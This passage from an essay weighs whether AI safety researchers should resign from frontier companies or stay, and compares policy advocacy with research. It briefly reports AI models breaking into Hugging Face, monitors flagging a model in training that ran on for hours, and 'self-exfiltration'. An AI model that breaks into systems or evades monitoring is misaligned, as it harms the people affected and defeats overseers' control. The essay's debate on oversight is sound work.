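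He did not accuse Anthropic of any particular misconduct. In an interview in *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), he said he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead, but feared it would have to, because companies under pressure to race cut corners. The headline called him a whistleblower, but he offered a judgement about the race and a description of his colleagues' fears. He did not tell those colleagues to resign. He asked whether they should put their heads down or use the moment to call for different conditions, which a researcher can do without leaving.

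A person who thinks it is wrong to help build something can justify resigning on grounds of conscience, even if resigning changes nothing. This reason applies more easily to Coxon's old job than to Benton's, because training more capable models contributes directly to the danger, while a safety researcher is trying to reduce it. A safety researcher has grounds to feel complicit only if her work also speeds up the race or makes a reckless company look careful. Benton said that some former colleagues feel caught, because less conscientious people will take their place if they stop, but they may take part in enormous harm if they continue.

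Some people leave mainly so they can speak freely. Miles Brundage, who did policy research at OpenAI, said when he left in October 2024 that he wanted more independence and freedom to publish, and that he expected to have more effect as a researcher and advocate at a non-profit. Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press but admit their fear in private. He also stressed that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic, because he left two months before his shares there would have vested. He still holds shares in OpenAI.

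How freely employees can speak is disputed. In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying that they had mishandled sensitive information. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese report on Robinson's resignation, Joshua Achiam, the company's chief futurist until July, did not think safety researchers should be free to disclose any technical secret, but he wanted OpenAI to say what kind of information could justify such a drastic step. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon's warning and kept his job, so employees can evidently voice alarm about AI in general, at least at Anthropic. They are not as free to reveal details of what happened inside the company, and resigning does not change that, since confidentiality duties usually outlast the job.

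Robinson resigned because he distrusted how OpenAI works, and he announced his resignation in an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October. OpenAI releases a product, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards. Robinson argued that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes the passage). In one of his examples, OpenAI tightened its defences after the Hugging Face attack, but they soon failed again. Monitors raised an alarm about a model in training, but nothing shut it down until someone stopped the run by hand two and a half hours later.

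Robinson compared this with nuclear plants and busy airports, where layers of backup and slow planning keep one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. He wrote that in his time at OpenAI he had not knowingly met a colleague with practical experience of preventing plane crashes or reactor meltdowns. He wanted companies to borrow from such industries and to develop a science for establishing whether a model makes safe choices when nobody is watching, before they build much stronger systems. He concluded that the push for safety would have to come from outside the companies, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese version of the essay. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported OpenAI's reply that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring.

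Robinson's evidence is more specific than Coxon's, and it comes from someone who had spent years documenting the company's safeguards. But it mostly concerns OpenAI, and a researcher who distrusts one employer can join another, as Leike did. The argument that safety researchers should leave every frontier company also requires the claim that competition makes all of them unsafe, whatever their culture. Benton makes that claim, and says Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack partly through luck.

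### Bengio's letter

Bengio addressed his letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had trained on his work. He began by admitting that for years he had wrongly played down colleagues' arguments that AI might be dangerous, because he could not face the thought that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that others would find the fixes in time. He called this motivated reasoning, believing what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. He had discussed such inner struggles earlier, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, after a BBC headline in May 2023 said that he felt "lost", words he denied using. He suggested there that these struggles might help explain why rational colleagues with similar values disagree so strongly about the danger.

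The letter asks company researchers to check whether they are doing the same. Bengio quoted Coxon, who told TIME of an "atmosphere of almost resignation" among colleagues who stayed. They had accepted that the race was happening and decided the best they could do was make their own work as safe as possible, even if they thought the race might well spin out of control. Bengio thinks they still have a choice.

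Self-interest is a reason for researchers to examine their beliefs, but it does not show which beliefs are wrong. A well-paid safety researcher has an obvious motive for thinking her work matters. Someone who has just resigned has a motive for thinking theirs did not, and Bengio, who was recruiting for LawZero in the same letter, has one for thinking the best safety work happens outside the companies.

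Bengio also made a more testable claim, that safety efforts at the companies are not slowing the race enough because they sometimes conflict with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. In the week before the letter, OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed the company's own safety tests, so internal safety work can stop a release. Both companies also paused some training while they investigated the summer's incidents. But OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, then its most capable public release. The safety work delayed particular products but did not stop the company from moving on to stronger ones, which is roughly what Bengio said.

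Bengio also rejected the companies' argument that each must win because China or a less scrupulous rival would otherwise get there first. He wrote that no company, and neither the United States nor China, is prepared to build such AI safely. Benton is leaving to help create political will, but Bengio does not expect sufficient regulation in time, even though the companies themselves are asking for it. He puts much of his hope in LawZero, which he said had just received commitments of more than $200 million from the Canadian and German governments. Critics doubt that its design would be as sound in practice as on paper, and think it may arrive too late because keeping up with the frontier is so expensive. Bengio himself wrote that LawZero lacks time, and it is hard to see how it would get more unless governments slow the race. His plan therefore seems to need some of the political success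 that he does not expect.

### Who would remain at the companies

The people who worry most about AI are the most likely to answer a call like Bengio's, and critics fear that their departure would leave decisions to colleagues who worry less. Suppose 30 people in a department of 100 would object to a risky launch. If 15 of them resign and only one in ten of their replacements would object, the number of objectors falls to 16 or 17. A similar drop occurs whenever the people who leave are more worried than the people who replace them.

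Those who want researchers to leave can answer that worried people already hold senior posts and the race continues. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, gave this argument some support in a response to Coxon. Writing in a personal capacity, he said that more senior employees are more concerned, but that the companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. If concern at the top has not slowed the companies, a few more concerned people lower down may not either. The argument is incomplete, because nobody knows how the companies would have behaved with a less worried staff. They might, for example, have gone ahead with the cancelled launch.

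Some of the most worried people are moving toward AI companies instead. On 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned, Paul Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its Safety and Security Committee, which has the final say on safety decisions. His seat gives him formal power over launches. Most safety researchers inside a company can only persuade, so they give up less influence by leaving than Christiano would.

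Researchers who leave also lose access to unreleased models, internal test results and candid conversations with colleagues. Bengio conceded that the greater information and resources inside companies are a real reason to stay. The loss is smaller for someone who joins an evaluator with access agreements than for someone who becomes a commentator. It also grows with time. Robinson was at OpenAI that summer, so he could describe an alarm that nobody acted on for two and a half hours, but much of what he knows about the company's safeguards will be out of date within a year or two. Former insiders can make the most of their knowledge only shortly after they leave, but an evaluator's access can be renewed.

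A single departure does little to slow the race, and a safety researcher's departure may do less than most. The company keeps its computers and the people who make its models more capable, and it can hire someone else. If the aim is to slow development, the people who should leave are Coxon's former colleagues in pretraining, but Bengio addresses his plea to people who put safety first. His argument can be stretched to cover safety researchers. If safety work makes models easier to ship, a company without it would have more trouble selling them. But the company might also ship them anyway with fewer safeguards, so it is hard to say whether losing its safety work would slow it down or make it more dangerous.

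Neither Benton nor Coxon claimed that his leaving would slow anything. Benton expects his new work to matter. Coxon hoped that the American companies might agree to limit their pace now that the Hugging Face attack had frightened them. Coxon also thought that preventing a global race might take more drastic steps, such as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

### Pledges to leave together

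Some people have proposed that researchers pledge to leave together. In a conditional version, each signatory promises to resign only once an agreed number of colleagues have signed, or once a company crosses a line named in advance, such as handing the design of its next model to AI without outside checks. Until the condition is met, signatories keep their jobs, their access and their say in decisions, so the pledge avoids the main drawbacks of resigning one by one. If it covered several companies, signatories would also worry less about their own employer falling behind a less careful rival.

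A threat of this kind has worked once, for a different purpose. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned, and he was back within days. The employees had a simple demand, job offers from Microsoft, and shares whose value depended on OpenAI surviving.

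A safety pledge would have few of these advantages. Signers would have to give up shares just as both companies prepare to sell stock to the public, Anthropic at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares after four months there, but a colleague with several years' worth would lose far more. There are also too few jobs for the people who would leave. METR is a small organisation, and LawZero would need far more than $200 million to hire hundreds of people used to frontier salaries and computing power.

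It is also unclear how many employees would sign a pledge to resign. In an online debate about whether company researchers should speak out, one sceptic expected fewer than 50 employees, out of thousands, to say publicly that they would rather everyone stopped. More than 1,300 people signed the July letter, but they asked only for tools to slow development, a much smaller commitment than promising to resign. A pledge would also have to attract people who train models, because if only the safety staff signed, the companies could let them go and carry on building.

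Any such pledge would probably have to come soon, because the companies are racing to build systems that can do AI research themselves. The closer they get, the less they have to fear from human researchers threatening to quit.

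## The view that researchers do more good by staying

Most safety researchers at frontier AI companies have kept their jobs, including some who are as worried as the people who resigned. These companies have the models most likely to become dangerous and employ the people who decide how to train and release them. Some who stay also think a worldwide ban on superhuman AI is so unlikely that they would rather work for smaller safety measures.

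In September 2025 critics asked company researchers who privately favoured a ban to say so in public, whether or not they stayed in their jobs. A long online debate followed, mostly between a safety researcher at Google DeepMind and an advocate of a halt.

### What a researcher can do from inside

An employee can study a new model before its release, while the company can still change how it trains the model. She can also ask the people who built it questions about it. One insider says their answers are about as good as those she would get elsewhere but come faster, because the companies hire for speed.

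She may also influence the company's decisions. The DeepMind researcher described large companies as loose collections of groups that do not always agree. A safety researcher might persuade engineers to use a safer training method, help executives make the right decision about a risky launch, or talk to the staff who decide which laws the company supports. Someone inside can learn which of these people will listen. The DeepMind researcher added that this depends heavily on the person, the job and the company. Outsiders can rarely check claims of such influence, because companies seldom announce that an employee persuaded them not to do something.

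Working for a small measure can also do more good, on average, than campaigning for a ban. Suppose a researcher has a one-in-ten chance of getting her company to adopt a safeguard that lowers the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. On average, she lowers the risk by a tenth of a point. If a ban would lower the risk by 20 points, she would have to raise the chance of a ban by half a percentage point to do as much good, which is a lot for one person. These numbers are invented, but someone who reasons this way can think a ban far better than any safeguard and still not campaign for one.

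The critics doubted that employees can trust their own estimates. Someone may join a company to push for big changes, accept one reasonable compromise after another, and end up with no argument for staying except that a replacement would be worse. They suggested that anyone considering such a job first imagine having quit in regret, or having stopped pushing, and ask how surprising that would be. They also advised asking people with good judgement to look for flaws in the plan.

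### Whether a ban is achievable

The DeepMind researcher thought a ban was politically unachievable, and that governments would probably carry it out badly even if it had some powerful supporters. The researcher also rejected a common reason for wanting a ban, that alignment is so hard that every current approach will fail. The researcher thought anyone campaigning for a policy should choose one that is more likely to happen.

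The advocate replied that the argument did not depend on a ban being likely. Officials who understood the danger would respond at least a little more sensibly, even if they never agreed to stop. A researcher who says that stopping would be better also accurately tells the public what she believes, whether or not the proposal succeeds.

The critics who had started the debate added an argument from game theory. In the stag hunt, hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. All of them would prefer the stag, but each will settle for a rabbit unless confident that the others will join in. Companies and governments willing to join a general halt likewise need to know that the others would stop. An employee can help without stopping work, by saying that she would support a halt and is meanwhile trying to make the race less dangerous.

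Some employees who joined the debate fitted this description. One, who worked on making Anthropic's models more capable, thought a decades-long moratorium would probably be much better than the present course. This person stayed because Anthropic's influence seemed valuable, but would probably have quit if many people at rival companies felt the same way. People at those companies may be waiting for the same evidence, which none of them can get if everyone keeps quiet.

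Another participant had signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause but now thought it had been premature. They argued that a pause was likely to be short, so it would do more good once researchers had stronger evidence of misalignment and AI systems that could do alignment research themselves. Calling for one too early could also use up political support that advocates would need later.

### Whether a few dozen voices would matter

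Famous scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton were already warning about AI, and other people were already calling the warnings overblown. The DeepMind researcher did not see how a handful of company employees would change that, and would have been shocked if more than 50, out of thousands, had called for everyone to stop. Even if half of all safety staff did so, many of the rest would sincerely disagree, and officials would still see a divided profession.

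The advocate thought the content of the message mattered more than the number of people. When company staff say only that AI is risky, an official may take it as a request for more funding or an argument for beating less careful rivals. An employee who asks governments to shut down every AI company, including her own, is much harder to misread. Several elected officials had told the advocate they noticed that people at the companies do not say this.

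The advocate granted that it might be hard to find more than 50 such employees, but thought a dozen respected people at one company could change what their colleagues felt able to say. The DeepMind researcher agreed that changing a company's culture was a good aim, but recommended doing it through internal memos, discussion in company channels and well-chosen examples of alarming behaviour by current models. The researcher warned that public statements might embarrass the company and lead executives to see safety staff as radical troublemakers and give them less say in particular decisions. The advocate accepted that, for a little-known researcher, an honest and courageous effort inside the company was probably even better than going public.

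A former OpenAI and DeepMind employee once shared the researcher's view but now sided with the advocate. This person thought most people in an organisation watch what everyone else seems to believe, so quiet persuasion achieves little in the long run and may strengthen the taboo on speaking honestly.

### Interviews and the company's permission

The two sides disagreed more sharply about researchers who give interviews. The DeepMind researcher said that a large company lets employees talk to journalists or appear on podcasts only if it trusts them not to cause damaging headlines. Its communications department often insists on the right to edit a podcast, and a host who hopes to interview other employees has a reason to agree. An employee who causes trouble will probably lose permission to give interviews, and one who kept making inflammatory remarks on prominent podcasts, against instructions,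 might be fired.

Researchers therefore choose their words carefully. They can say "self-exfiltration", for example, where a headline writer would say that an AI had escaped from its data centre. The DeepMind researcher tried to say only true things in interviews and avoided subjects on which they could say nothing worthwhile. The researcher was describing how cautious companies behave in general, and was unsure how severely they would punish a single lapse.

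The advocate's main objection was that such interviews mislead people, because listeners who hear a safety researcher talk cheerfully about technical progress conclude that the scientists have things under control. The advocate proposed a modest test, in which the researcher mentions in passing that the whole situation is crazy and that stopping would be better, then goes on to talk about the research. If a company forbids even that, the advocate thought, it is using its safety research for public relations, and the researcher would do better to leave and say why.

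The DeepMind researcher admitted that viewers of one of their own recent interviews might draw wrong conclusions, and called this a real drawback, though one worth accepting. Audiences should assume that anyone representing a large company is not being completely frank, but they still cannot tell which subjects the guest avoided, or whether a full account would be more or less alarming. Podcast hosts could at least tell their audience when a company had the right to edit the interview.

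They also disagreed about what a restrictive media policy reveals. The DeepMind researcher thought it revealed little, because press officers don't choose training methods or approve launches. The advocate agreed that large companies are inconsistent, but thought a researcher who received a warning could use that inconsistency by asking senior managers whether they stood by the warning.

The advocate believed that alignment researchers help make the race look acceptable, and that policymakers would be much more likely to notice if all of them resigned in protest. The DeepMind researcher expected the companies to cope, because many other employees work on getting models to follow instructions and a company could easily present them to policymakers as its alignment staff. The researcher accepted that a mass resignation with public warnings would have some effect, but was unsure how much. By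 the end, the two still disagreed about whether influence inside a company is worth the false impression that a careful interview can leave.

### The *Pacing the Frontier* statement

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, employees of several frontier companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories warned that automated AI research might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and asked the US government to back international work on technical methods and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the initiative, according to Allwork.Space's *More Than 1,100 Tech Workers Urge U.S. To Back Global Effort* (2026).

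The statement had 1,224 signatures by the next day, when the blogger thezvi reprinted its full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. It had 1,324 when the programmer Simon Willison wrote about it in early August. The following figures come from a tally Andrew Trask made on the first evening, which thezvi also reprinted.

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn |
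|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google / DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |
| All three | 4.2% | 1,095 | 26,259 |

These shares are rough. Trask counted signatures by searching the web page for each company's name and took the staff numbers from LinkedIn. The Google signatories include people outside DeepMind, such as a security executive at Google Cloud, so the share for DeepMind could be lower. The staff totals include salespeople, recruiters and others who do no research. The share of safety researchers who signed was probably much higher, but the tally does not count them separately.

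Many of the signatories were senior, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Jan Leike also signed, as did Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who wrote that having the option to change pace was "obviously good". Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, wrote that the models were doing more of his team's work every month. His signature matters because a slowdown would have to restrain the people who train models as well as those who study their safety.

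OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. The day after it appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Staff at those two companies were therefore hardly defying their employers by signing. The request also suited the companies' commercial interests fairly well, since neither would fall behind its rivals if everyone slowed down.

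The statement did not call for any company to slow down at the time. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that the signatories he had talked to did not want a pause but wanted the option of slowing down later, with a third party to support it. The statement also did not specify when a slowdown should begin or how governments would enforce it, and it did not mention extinction.

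People with very different views could therefore sign it, as some signatories' comments show. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the public list from the first day, when it had 1,134 signatures and 70 comments. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, feared every path he could see without a near-term negotiated slowdown. Only one commenter, Micah Carroll of OpenAI, mentioned a ban, and he said only that the world might urgently want one soon.

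So the many signatures on this much milder request did not refute the earlier doubt that 50 employees would call for everyone to stop. A text like the Future of Life Institute's 2025 open letter, quoted in CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, would be a closer test. The letter called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe. More than 50,000 people signed it, but that total does not show how many worked at frontier companies.

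### Soares's objections to the wording

Nate Soares, whose organisation MIRI wants a worldwide halt, was glad the statement existed and praised its clarity about automated AI research and its direct request for help. But he thought it was "decent by the standards of 2024" and still played down the danger. He criticised the text clause by clause, and thezvi reprinted and answered his criticism.

The statement opens with the claim that AI could help create a dramatically better future but that this outcome "is not guaranteed". Soares thought this a strange way to describe a disagreement in which some experts put the chance of destroying civilisation at 2 to 20% and others above 90%. He wrote that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, it would close immediately. He also disliked the phrase "to realize AI's potential" because it implies that AI is a good thing that needs some extra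 care, when its potential includes wiping people out.

Soares thought "emerging risks" could be read in two ways. A casual reader might think of the recent hacking incidents, while many signatories were thinking of machines that replace humanity. He thought the references to security measures and oversight made the problem sound manageable by ordinary means, and he considered those means useless against an AI that is rapidly improving itself. He would have written that society may need the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

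thezvi agreed with much of this and preferred Soares's version of that sentence, but pointed out that the word "stop" would have cost a lot of signatures. On this view, the vagueness about risks was deliberate and correct. "Pace" was a good choice because people could support preparing for a slowdown without agreeing that it was time for one.

The DeepMind researcher had made a similar complaint to Soares's in the 2025 debate, from the other side. Many readers had applauded an employee for writing that it is bad to race to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to make it safe, and that coordination to avoid this would be welcome. The researcher objected that even a firm opponent of a ban could agree with that sentence. A mild statement can show that a worry is widespread, but an official who wants to know whether experts would support a halt has to ask them separately.

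### Speaking bluntly and keeping the job

Some comments on the list were much blunter than the statement, including two from people who gave their names and employers. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, an operations manager at Anthropic, called building machines smarter than people without knowing how to control them "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do". Swante Scholz of Google worried that his company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe much more likely.

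Evan Hubinger, who also signed, is a stronger example because he leads alignment research and endorsed Jacob Coxon's warning about extinction individually rather than in a joint statement. He did not have to resign first, but he is senior and did not accuse Anthropic of misconduct.

Employees who expect punishment tend to keep quiet, so the people who have spoken out are probably those with the least to fear. Their cases don't show that speaking out is safe everywhere. About a quarter of the signatures that akrolsmir copied, 267 of 1,134, were anonymous. Some of these signers may have been hiding from strangers online rather than from their managers, but they withheld their names even though the statement was mild and several of the industry's leaders had signed it.

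Employees can also fear speaking publicly more than the actual danger warrants. The former OpenAI and DeepMind employee in the 2025 debate recalled a vague dread of it, even when they hardly cared whether they kept their job at OpenAI. Looking back, they often couldn't identify a specific consequence worth fearing. Companies could make it easier for employees to speak by stating clearly which subjects are confidential and promising not to punish opinions about the rest. The critics had asked employees with influence to press for such a promise, and to say publicly if their company refused.

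Resigning helps most when a researcher wants to criticise her employer repeatedly or campaign for a policy it opposes. She no longer needs the communications department's permission, and she no longer has influence inside the company to lose. But she may still own shares in the company, which could give it leverage over her. OpenAI has promised not to cancel the vested shares of current or former employees, whether or not they signed a non-disparagement agreement. When asked to give up any power to stop outspoken employees from selling their shares, it only repeated that promise.

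## Whether policy work needs researchers or professional advocates

Policy work already has its own professionals, including lawyers who draft bills, lobbyists who know which congressional aide handles which subject, and campaign managers who can fill a hall. Some people in AI safety think policy goes wrong without people who know the technology well. Others think the field already has plenty of people who understand AI but very few who can persuade a politician, so it should hire professional advocates instead of retraining alignment researchers.

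### Christiano and Irving in government

Two of the best-known alignment researchers started government jobs in April 2024. One of them, Paul Christiano, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, despite objections to his appointment. He had led alignment research at OpenAI and then founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that does theoretical work. According to *Paul Christiano (Fed)*, a page from NIST, the standards agency that houses the institute, his job was to design and run tests of frontier models, mainly for abilities that matter to national security. He was also to advise on testing methods and reducing the risks.

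Christiano stayed on after the change of administration in 2025, when the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. It is unclear whether he still works for the government. When the foundation announced his appointment in September 2026, it described him as a senior technical adviser at CAISI who would recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations, but Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) referred to his government job in the past tense. If he did keep the job, the recusals ruled out most of the work the institute had hired him to do.

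Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind for the UK AI Security Institute, where he was research director and then chief scientist. According to *Reflections on AISI*, which he wrote as he prepared to leave in 2026, he at first spent about 80% of his technical advising time on safety cases, structured arguments that a particular system is safe enough to use. By the end he spent about 80% of it across most of the institute's research teams and the rest on alignment. He also advised on policy, and within days of arriving he was checking the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, a set of safety promises that AI companies made at a summit in May 2024.

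Irving had expected to give up technical research to advise on policy, because he assumed that most of the safety work he cared about had to happen inside an AI company, with its computing power and access to the newest models. He now calls that "a bad take", because company researchers tend to pursue a narrow range of strategies and leave many others to outsiders. He left the government institute for family reasons and moved back to California, where he is cofounder and chief scientist of Resolution, a non-profit alignment research organisation. Several members of the institute's alignment team also left to join him there.

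Christiano's and Irving's careers support the view that government needs researchers for its technical work, since a lobbyist could not have designed Christiano's tests or judged a safety case. They show much less about who should argue for a law, because neither man's job was mainly to persuade legislators. Irving writes that he often saw technical reasoning shape important policy choices, but most of his examples are confidential, and in the same essay he encourages readers to apply for jobs at the institute.

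A technical official's influence also depends on the politicians in charge. Chris Fall resigned as director of CAISI after about three months. The Next Web's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* reported that his departure left the agency without permanent leadership while Washington was rethinking how to police frontier models.

### A few hours with a congressional office

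Researchers may be able to influence a bill without changing jobs. In *On exporting agency to Washington, DC*, ethanelasky (2026) complained that AI safety researchers around San Francisco end conversations about the race between companies by saying that more regulation is needed, as if they had no say in its contents. Congress may pass a bipartisan AI safety bill next session, and its wording is still open because these bills attract less attention and partisan feeling than most.

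Congressional staff sometimes write bills or amendments themselves, and busy members rely on their expertise. Many staff want to learn about AI but don't know whom to trust. According to ethanelasky, staff in offices promoting safety bills would especially like to talk to safety researchers, including current and former AI company employees, but too few of these conversations happen.

ethanelasky's main example is a proposal for the government to license independent organisations to evaluate AI models. People involved in the drafting described several possible conditions. Evaluators might have to be for-profit businesses, refuse money from funders with ties to AI companies, or wait some time before hiring anyone who had just left one. Rules like these could shut out METR and Apollo Research, two of the most experienced evaluators. An AI company could then choose a weaker licensed evaluator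 and avoid blame for not using the best one.

Many of the people best able to investigate a frontier model have worked for a company that builds them, so the waiting period could delay hires like Joe Benton's move from Anthropic to METR. A lawyer who didn't know the field might see the waiting period as an ordinary safeguard against conflicts of interest. Spotting the problem requires knowledge of the field, but not experience in alignment research. An advocate who had spent a year around evaluators would probably spot it.

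ethanelasky estimates that reading the bills, deciding what to ask for and talking to a local office takes several hours. A researcher would check whether her representative sits on a relevant committee, ask for the staff member who handles AI, mention that she lives in the district and bring a memo of no more than three pages. ethanelasky thinks this is an excellent use of time for researchers who are good at talking to people outside the technology world, and probably a worse one for others.

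The evidence for this is thin. ethanelasky heard about the draft conditions in private conversations and could not say who had described them. The post also gives no example of a researcher who changed a bill this way. Getting the meetings, at least, seems feasible. In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, Akash and hath discuss the 50 to 70 meetings Akash had with congressional staff in May and June 2023.

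### Fellowships and the skills researchers lack

A researcher who wants to work in government full-time can apply for a policy fellowship. Horizon, one of the best known, recruits people with expertise in a technology, teaches them how federal policymaking works, and helps them find a temporary place in a congressional office, a federal agency or a think tank. The host gets an expert it might not have been able to hire, and the fellow gets experience and contacts that can lead to a permanent job. Outside donors fund the programme, which has drawn criticism. Some government offices hire people straight from technical jobs, and ethanelasky suggests Horizon to those who cannot get in that way.

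*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a 2026 review of hiring in the field, counts roughly 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for governance and policy work. Its author guesses that a few hundred people finish them each year, compared with an expected 2,000 to 2,500 from the research fellowships in 2026. At least a few of the policy programmes left places unfilled, even though most had plenty of applicants. A fellowship also cannot remove every obstacle, since some government posts require citizenship, a security clearance or a degree in law or policy, and most of the work is in capitals such as Washington or Brussels.

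In late 2025 MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Those who discussed governance jobs said that many technically strong candidates do not know how government works. They may not know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch or what tools regulators have. Candidates can learn some of this from books, but they have to spend time in government to develop a sense of timing and the habit of working with both parties.

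The interviewees also said that people who succeed in policy have the temperament to build relationships with those who disagree with them, accept compromises and persist through slow, frustrating procedures. They spend much of their time explaining technical matters to non-experts in meetings and memos. The interviewees recommended placing trainees directly in congressional offices, agencies or think tanks, which they considered far more useful than an isolated policy project. MATS warned that it had conducted fewer interviews about governance than about technical work, so these are the impressions of a small group.

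Both sources found demand for people who combine technical and policy knowledge. The review also found that employers want experienced political operators, but it relied on unpublished data, and its author was less sure about policy hiring than about any other part of the field. These findings suggest that technical knowledge is valuable in policy mainly when combined with other skills.

An employer who needs knowledge of both AI and politics can teach politics to a researcher or AI to a political professional. Several participants in a discussion of hiring for non-research jobs thought the second was much faster. They said a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety in weeks, while the judgement and contacts that senior jobs require take years to build. That is plausible for someone who will brief legislators, but much less so for someone who will have to decide whether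 a company's test results can be trusted.

### Green-Lowe's count of researchers and advocates

In 2025 Jason Green-Lowe argued that the field had too few advocates. He ran the Center for AI Policy, a lobbying group that Thomas Larsen had founded. By his count, the United States had 202.5 full-time-equivalent AI governance researchers and 55.75 full-time-equivalent advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate.

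He listed people from the public websites of organisations he knew of, checked some of them on LinkedIn, and sorted everyone by job title. He counted fellows and policy analysts as researchers, and communications directors and government relations staff as advocates. Managers and support staff had their time divided between the two groups. He left out government employees, most professors, and anyone who opposed all coordination on AI. He did not publish the list because many people in AI policy prefer to keep a low profile, so readers cannot check his classifications.

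Green-Lowe also left out his own ten staff, because most of the field's large donors had refused to fund the Center and he expected everyone there to need a new job soon. If all ten had counted as advocates, the ratio would have been about 3.1. He had an interest in donors spending more on advocacy, but McAleese's worldwide list also contains few advocates.

Green-Lowe's count compares two groups within AI governance and does not cover technical alignment researchers. His first aim was to move people from writing policy papers to talking to politicians. His figures therefore do not show that the field has too many interpretability researchers or that they should become lobbyists.

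### His arithmetic on core and support staff

Green-Lowe regards advocates as the core staff of AI governance and researchers as their support. A support worker makes each core worker more effective, so her value depends on how many core workers there are. Green-Lowe compares researchers to surveyors and advocates to carpenters. One full-time surveyor helps a crew of 1,000 lay out a large housing estate, but on a site with one carpenter and five surveyors, another surveyor adds almost nothing. Green-Lowe thinks one of the five should learn carpentry, even if it takes six months.

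Even if researchers make advocates more effective, adding an advocate can increase persuasion more than adding a researcher. Suppose there are A advocates, each doing one unit of persuasion, and each of R researchers makes every advocate more effective by a fraction g. Total persuasion is then A(1 + gR). One more advocate adds 1 + gR, and one more researcher adds gA. The extra advocate therefore adds more whenever researchers outnumber advocates, whatever the value of g.

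A researcher who changed jobs might be a poor advocate at first. If she were a fraction s as good as current advocates, the move would still be worthwhile as long as s(1 + gR) was greater than gA. With Green-Lowe's figures, that is always true if s is at least 0.28, which is A divided by R. If his account is right, even a fairly weak advocate does more good than one more researcher.

Alignment research can matter even if advocates never use it, because a better way of training or monitoring a model can help as soon as a company adopts it. Many policy papers may matter only when advocates use them, but some governance research reaches officials without a lobbyist's help, as Irving's advice did.

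Green-Lowe also assumes that more persuasion is better, whatever the advocates are promoting. He thinks almost any AI law would be much better than none, and that a mediocre bill with strong support at the right moment will pass when an excellent one without support fails. ethanelasky believes that some of the smaller bills might increase the danger, and the conditions on evaluators show how that could happen. People who check the details of a law are more valuable if a careless law is likely to do harm.

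The ratio has probably also changed since 2025. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that AI safety and populist groups spent $44.4 million on the 2026 midterm elections. Paying for advertisements is different from hiring people to meet legislators, so this figure does not show how many advocates there are now.

### Researchers as part-time advocates

Green-Lowe considered the objection that many researchers already do some advocacy. He made what he saw as a generous assumption, that all 200 or so governance researchers spent a tenth of their time on advocacy and were half as effective per hour as professional advocates. Counting that time as advocacy would add the equivalent of 10 advocates and subtract the equivalent of 20 researchers, leaving about 180 researchers and 65 advocates, a ratio of nearly three to one.

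Green-Lowe expected part-time advocates to be less effective for several reasons. A full-time advocate gives the same pitch dozens of times and improves it by watching how politicians react. Her employer can pay for an office near the Capitol and a database of congressional staff, which would make little sense for someone who visits twice a year. Research also tends to attract people who like working alone, while advocacy suits people who enjoy meeting strangers. He suspected that many researchers overestimate their influence, because a paper with recommendations for policymakers may never reach one. He suggested they ask themselves which officials they had spoken to that month and what those officials would now do differently.

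Even so, he urged researchers who had spent four weeks on a paper to spend another eight hours getting it to someone who could act on it. That is close to the several hours ethanelasky recommends, so the two disagree less than it first appears. A short visit can help when a researcher has something specific to say about a bill, but it cannot replace the work of someone who follows the bill for months and returns to the same office whenever the text changes.

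### The case for ordinary organisers

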